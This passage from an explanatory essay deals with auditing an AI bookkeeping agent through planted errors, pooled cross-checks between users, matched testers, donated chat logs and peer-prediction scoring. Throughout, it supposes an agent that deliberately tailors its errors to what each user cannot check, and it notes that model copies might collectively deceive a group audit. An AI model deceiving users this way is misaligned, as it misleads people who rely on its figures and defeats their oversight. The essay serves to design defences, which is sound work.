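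The owner can test a checker by planting errors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. The owner could put ten mistakes into a copy of the ledger, including some in the insurance and other accruals, and ask the bookkeeper to check those entries. If he finds seven, she might assume that he catches about 70% of errors. With 20 draws from the 160, that would lower her chance of finding at least one of the eight errors from 66.5% to about 52%. Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate, since his true rate could be anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

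## Can many users check together what none can check alone?

The bakery owner may more easily find a checker who knows what he doesn't among the agent's other users than among bookkeepers for hire. An insurance broker who uses the same agent would see from her contract that $230 is the wrong monthly share of a $3,000 premium. She could tell him whether his caterer charged too much for pastries.

Pooling complaints in a shared list of the errors they notice would not help the broker and the baker against an agent that tailors its errors. The agent gets the insurance right for the broker and the flour right for the baker, so neither has anything to report, and the list stays empty however many people join. A pooled audit, in which the broker checks the baker's insurance entries and the baker checks the broker's catering bills, can find errors that neither would have complained about.

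Complaints are a poor guide even to ordinary errors. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to make public. Claude labeled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong, and only 12% were plainly visible from the user's reaction. In one common pattern, the user accepted a confident wrong answer.

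Some of the silent users may have noticed the error and left. Most of the conversations also ended after one answer, before the user could object, and in longer ones 50% of failures were invisible. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the same requests to newer models, the models failed less often. Most of the failures were still invisible, but this test had no users who could have objected to the new answers.

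### Ten owners and 500 claims

Suppose ten business owners use the same agent for advice on ten subjects, such as insurance, payroll and food prices. Each owner knows one subject, and no two know the same one. In a month, the agent gives each owner 50 claims, five on each subject, and two of the 45 outside her own subject are wrong. Together, the owners receive 500 claims, 20 of which are wrong.

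Pooling the owners' complaints reveals none of the 20 errors. If each claim instead goes to the owner who knows its subject, and owners never miss an error in their own subject, they find all 20. Each owner still judges 50 claims, but all 50 are now on the subject she knows.

The owners can save most of the work by exchanging a random tenth of the claims, or about five for each owner to judge. Each error then has a 10% chance of reaching someone who can recognise it. On average they find two errors, and they have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one. An owner who sent out a tenth of only her own claims would find at least one of her two errors about 19% of the time. A small exchange is therefore better for exposing a bad agent than for correcting the owners' books.

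The claims also have to reach people who can check them. If each owner sent every claim outside her subject to one of the other nine at random, an error would have a one in nine chance of reaching the person who could recognise it. The group would find about two errors, the same as with the random tenth, but would have to read 450 claims instead of 50.

Knowledge rarely divides up so neatly, and people miss things. The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

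| What the owners know | Errors found by exchanging everything | Chance of finding at least one by exchanging a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Each subject has one perfect checker | 20 | 88% |
| Each subject has one checker, who recognises 70% of errors | 14 | 77% |
| Only six of the ten subjects have a checker | 11 | 68% |
| All ten owners know the same subject | 0 | 0% |

The figures for six subjects assume that the agent spreads each owner's errors across everything she doesn't know. An agent that knew who was in the group could put all 20 errors in the four subjects without a checker, and the exchange would find none. Tailoring errors to the group is harder than tailoring them to one person, because the agent has to know about all ten people.

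Some overlap in what owners know is useful. If two owners know insurance and each independently recognises 70% of errors, together they will catch 91%.

General knowledge of a subject isn't always enough, though. The broker knows how to spread a premium over a year, but he can't judge the baker's entry without her contract. Another baker can't know from experience how many sacks of flour she received. An exchange of bookkeeping entries therefore has to include the documents behind them.

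### Matched testers and volunteer shoppers

Investigators of housing discrimination also compare experiences, because one homeseeker's experience shows little by itself. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports more than 8,000 tests in 28 American metropolitan areas. In each test, a white tester and a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester of the same sex and similar age asked about the same advertised home. Both presented themselves as well able to afford it, and each separately recorded what happened.

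Estate agents rarely refused anyone an appointment, but they showed Black homebuyers 17.7% fewer homes than the white buyers they were paired with. A buyer who sees four homes has no reason to complain if she doesn't know that a similar buyer saw five.

Some differences are due to chance, so Turner and colleagues subtract the share of tests in which the minority tester did better from the share in which the white tester did better. This gives a cautious estimate of systematic discrimination. Researchers comparing how an AI agent treats two users would need a similar correction, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

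Matched testers can catch some errors without knowing the right answer. If the baker and the broker each give the agent the same insurance contract, and it writes $230 for her and $250 for him, at least one figure is wrong. If it writes $230 for both, the figure could still be wrong, and someone who knows about insurance has to check it.

In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues propose auditing online platforms in a similar way. They argue that one person's searches are unlikely to give a broad picture of a system that personalises its results. They also acknowledge that traditional audit studies deceive people and waste their time, and they think only an important question can justify this.

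Researchers who test platforms often use false accounts and hide this so that the platforms treat them like ordinary users. As its title suggests, *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) concerns the legal risk of doing this. Researchers can avoid some of the pretence by working with volunteers who use their own accounts.

In September 2025, three American organisations asked volunteers to add the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop to their baskets on the grocery delivery service Instacart at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 74% of the items appeared at more than one price, and that the highest price for those items was on average 13% above the lowest. At one shop in Washington, a dozen eggs cost from $3.99 to $4.79. No shopper could have discovered this from her own screen alone, but anyone could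 see it by comparing screenshots. Instacart ended the pricing program that December, according to Fortune (2025).

The price differences had no clear connection with age, race, sex, income or how often people used Instacart, so they aren't evidence that the company fitted its prices to the shopper. The test also shows that volunteer checks can lose much of their data, since only 193 of the 437 participants sent in usable records.

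Language models can now act as the testers. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes 810 conversations about mental health, in which simulated users with 30 different profiles each talked three times with each of nine chatbots. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a model runs each fake account according to an invented person's age, race, education, home and politics.

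These profiles describe what kind of person the user is, but the two-client test for tailoring would need profiles that also list which facts each simulated user could confirm.

A simulated user may still get different treatment from a real one. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that the same prompt can get different answers through a model's API and in a real user's ChatGPT or Gemini session, because the chatbot personalises its replies. An agent with a year of the baker's messages could therefore behave differently from a fresh copy. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) advises auditors who test a copy to run at least a small manual audit of the real chatbot and check that the two behave alike.

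### Donated conversations

Data donation avoids this problem because people hand over conversations they have already had. European data protection law lets users request their own records from a company, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected ChatGPT histories from 300 people who had requested theirs this way. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria.

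Donated chat logs can also reveal harm that a company might not report. For *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), 19 people donated 390,447 messages. The researchers found the donors through journalists and a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A collection like this can show how such conversations develop, but not how common they are.

Donors differ from other users in less obvious ways too. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 people who donated their chats were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer, and disclosed more about themselves. People also choose which conversations to share, which *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) notes as a limitation of 553 transcripts from users of the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI. In a pooled audit, owners who choose what to exchange would probably leave out entries they find embarrassing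 or dull. Drawing entries at random from everything the agent wrote would prevent that.

In these projects, researchers or their software analysed the conversations. To run a pooled audit, they would have to send one donor's conversation to another donor who knew its subject. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is the closest large-scale example. For this study, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC brought together 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Their journalists judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the EBU's press release (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem.

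A Finnish reader might notice a mistake about her own parliament but not one about Portugal's. A group of newsrooms can judge both, and can also tell whether an error is local or widespread. But the journalists were testing answers for their employers, not exchanging answers that readers had received. Broadcasters also compete with chatbots for people's attention, so it would be worth having someone else repeat the test.

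### Paying for honest reports without an answer key

Judging other people's claims mostly benefits those people, so a reviewer may be tempted to approve everything unread, and nobody can grade her work without the right answers. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a solution called peer prediction, which rewards a report by how well it predicts what another person reports.

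In their example, a product is equally likely to be high or low quality. Put in terms of customers, 85% of the people who try a high-quality product like it, and 45% of those who try a low-quality one do. Suppose a customer dislikes hers. The product is probably low quality, but there is still a 54% chance that the next customer will like it. If the scheme paid her for agreeing with the next customer, she would do best to falsely report that she liked it.

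Peer prediction turns her report into a forecast instead. If she reports that she disliked the product, the forecast gives a 54% chance that the next customer will like it. If she reports that she liked it, the forecast is 71%. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever the next customer reports. Having disliked the product, she can expect one of these scores:

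Honest report: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69

False report: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75

The honest report does better because the overconfident forecast scores very badly whenever the next customer dislikes the product. The organisers can add the same number of points to every score so that people earn something for taking part.

Two owners who know insurance could judge the same entry and receive points in this way. But in the group of ten owners, each subject had only one expert, so nobody else could give an informed opinion for that expert to predict. To reward honest checking with this method, a group needs at least two members who know something about the same question.

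The method also assumes that each person expects the others to be honest. If every customer always reported liking the product, each would score ln 0.71, or about −0.34. Honest customers average about −0.63, so a group that approved everything without checking would score higher than an honest one.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a newer version of the method to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer the same question. A further model, the "expert", estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without and then with another model's answer as a guide. If A_s is the answer that serves as a guide and A_t the answer to predict, the model that gave A_s scores

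log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t).

An answer that doesn't improve the prediction scores nothing, so if all the models gave the same empty reply and the expert had come to expect it, none of them would gain. Qiu and colleagues show that when everyone starts with the same expectations, honesty is a stable strategy, and no other stable outcome has a higher expected payoff.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over those with low scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters and nobody gave it the right answers. A model that judged answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the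 deceptive models were over 100 times the size of the expert.

Another of their theorems comes closer to tailoring. People and models have different expectations, so a liar could aim at the expectations of one particular judge. Qiu and colleagues prove that such lies stop being worthwhile, or nearly so, if the participants and the experts are numerous and come from the same varied population. The number that guarantees this is

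16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ].

Here I₀ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L₀ limits how far expectations differ, ε is the most anyone could gain by lying, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If I₀ and L₀ add up to 1, ε is 0.1, there are two possible answers and δ is 5%, the formula requires more than 600 participants and as many experts. Smaller groups may do well enough, as they did in the experiments, but the theorem gives no guarantee for ten shopkeepers.

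The deceptive models in these experiments were instructed or trained to deceive in general and didn't choose lies to suit a particular judge, so the results don't directly test tailoring. The theorems also don't cover models that deceive together. Copies of the same model might have a similar effect without coordinating. If ten copies all use last year's insurance share, their wrong answers will predict one another very well.

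### Objections and replies

Few owners would want strangers to read their accounts, and the people best able to judge a bakery's costs are often other bakers. Software can remove names and places, as it did for the donated messages about delusions. But in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), clues such as the names of schools and employers remained in the 17,930 messages even though the researchers' scan had found no direct identifiers. The researchers therefore kept the transcripts within the team and paraphrased them instead of quoting them.

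A bookkeeping exchange can't remove every detail from an entry, because checkers need the supplier, date and amount. It could send out single entries with the relevant document, rather than whole ledgers, and choose checkers from other towns. In technical schemes such as *P2NIA* (2025), a platform helps an auditor measure fairness between groups while limiting what she learns about individuals. This requires the platform's cooperation, and group averages wouldn't tell the baker whether her insurance entry is right.

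An exchange can't help with facts that only one person knows. But many facts that look private to a business owner are also known to the other party in the transaction, who may be willing to confirm an amount. Nobody else in the group knows about the baker's cash payment for the drain, but the man who cleared it does, and the driver knows how much flour he delivered.

Shared misconceptions are harder to deal with. If all ten owners believe that the whole insurance premium belongs in the month they paid it, they will approve that error in one another's books and may even "correct" entries that were right. Paying them by peer prediction doesn't solve this, because each accurately predicts what the others will report. Adding an accountant to the group or planting known errors would help. The owners would also have to judge the entries themselves, since one who is short of time might paste another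 owner's entry into her own copy of the agent and pass on its verdict.

Participants may also lie. A competitor could report errors that don't exist, or the company that sells the agent could sign up under other names and approve everything. Earlier research on shared audits mostly left this out. In *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), several auditors divide a fixed number of questions between them and all follow the same strategy in good faith. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) allows for untrustworthy auditors. It compares each auditor's new reports only with her own earlier ones, so that it doesn't penalise an honest auditor whose experience is unusual. An auditor who had lied in the same way from the beginning would presumably be harder to detect.

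The exchange could also require anyone who reports an error to give the correct figure and the document that supports it, which makes a false accusation easy to refute. False approvals are more dangerous because they come with no evidence to check. If one participant in ten approves everything, sending each entry to two people chosen at random reduces the chance that it reaches only such participants to about 1%. This again requires two people who know the subject.

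Someone has to organise and pay for this kind of checking. The federal housing study cost $9 million, according to Black America Web's *Housing Discrimination* (2013), or roughly $1,100 a test. On Long Island, the newspaper Newsday ran its own tests of estate agents and found that they treated Black testers unequally 49% of the time. Suffolk County then promised to hire an outside agency to continue the testing. Advocacy groups ran the Instacart test with unpaid shoppers. The conversations in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) came from a commercial data provider that pays people for their chat histories.

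A small exchange between owners would take less work, since each of the ten has to judge only about five claims a month. The owners could also fund payments for honest reports from their own points or fees. In an early version of peer prediction, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) balance the budget by charging each payment to a participant whose report doesn't affect it, so nobody can reduce her own charges by changing her report.

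The agent's provider could most easily run an exchange, because it already holds everyone's material and could work out who knows what. But it would be choosing its own auditors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did, and it would hold a list of who knows what, which an agent would need to tailor its errors to the group. A trade association could keep that list where the agent can't read it, and charge its members.
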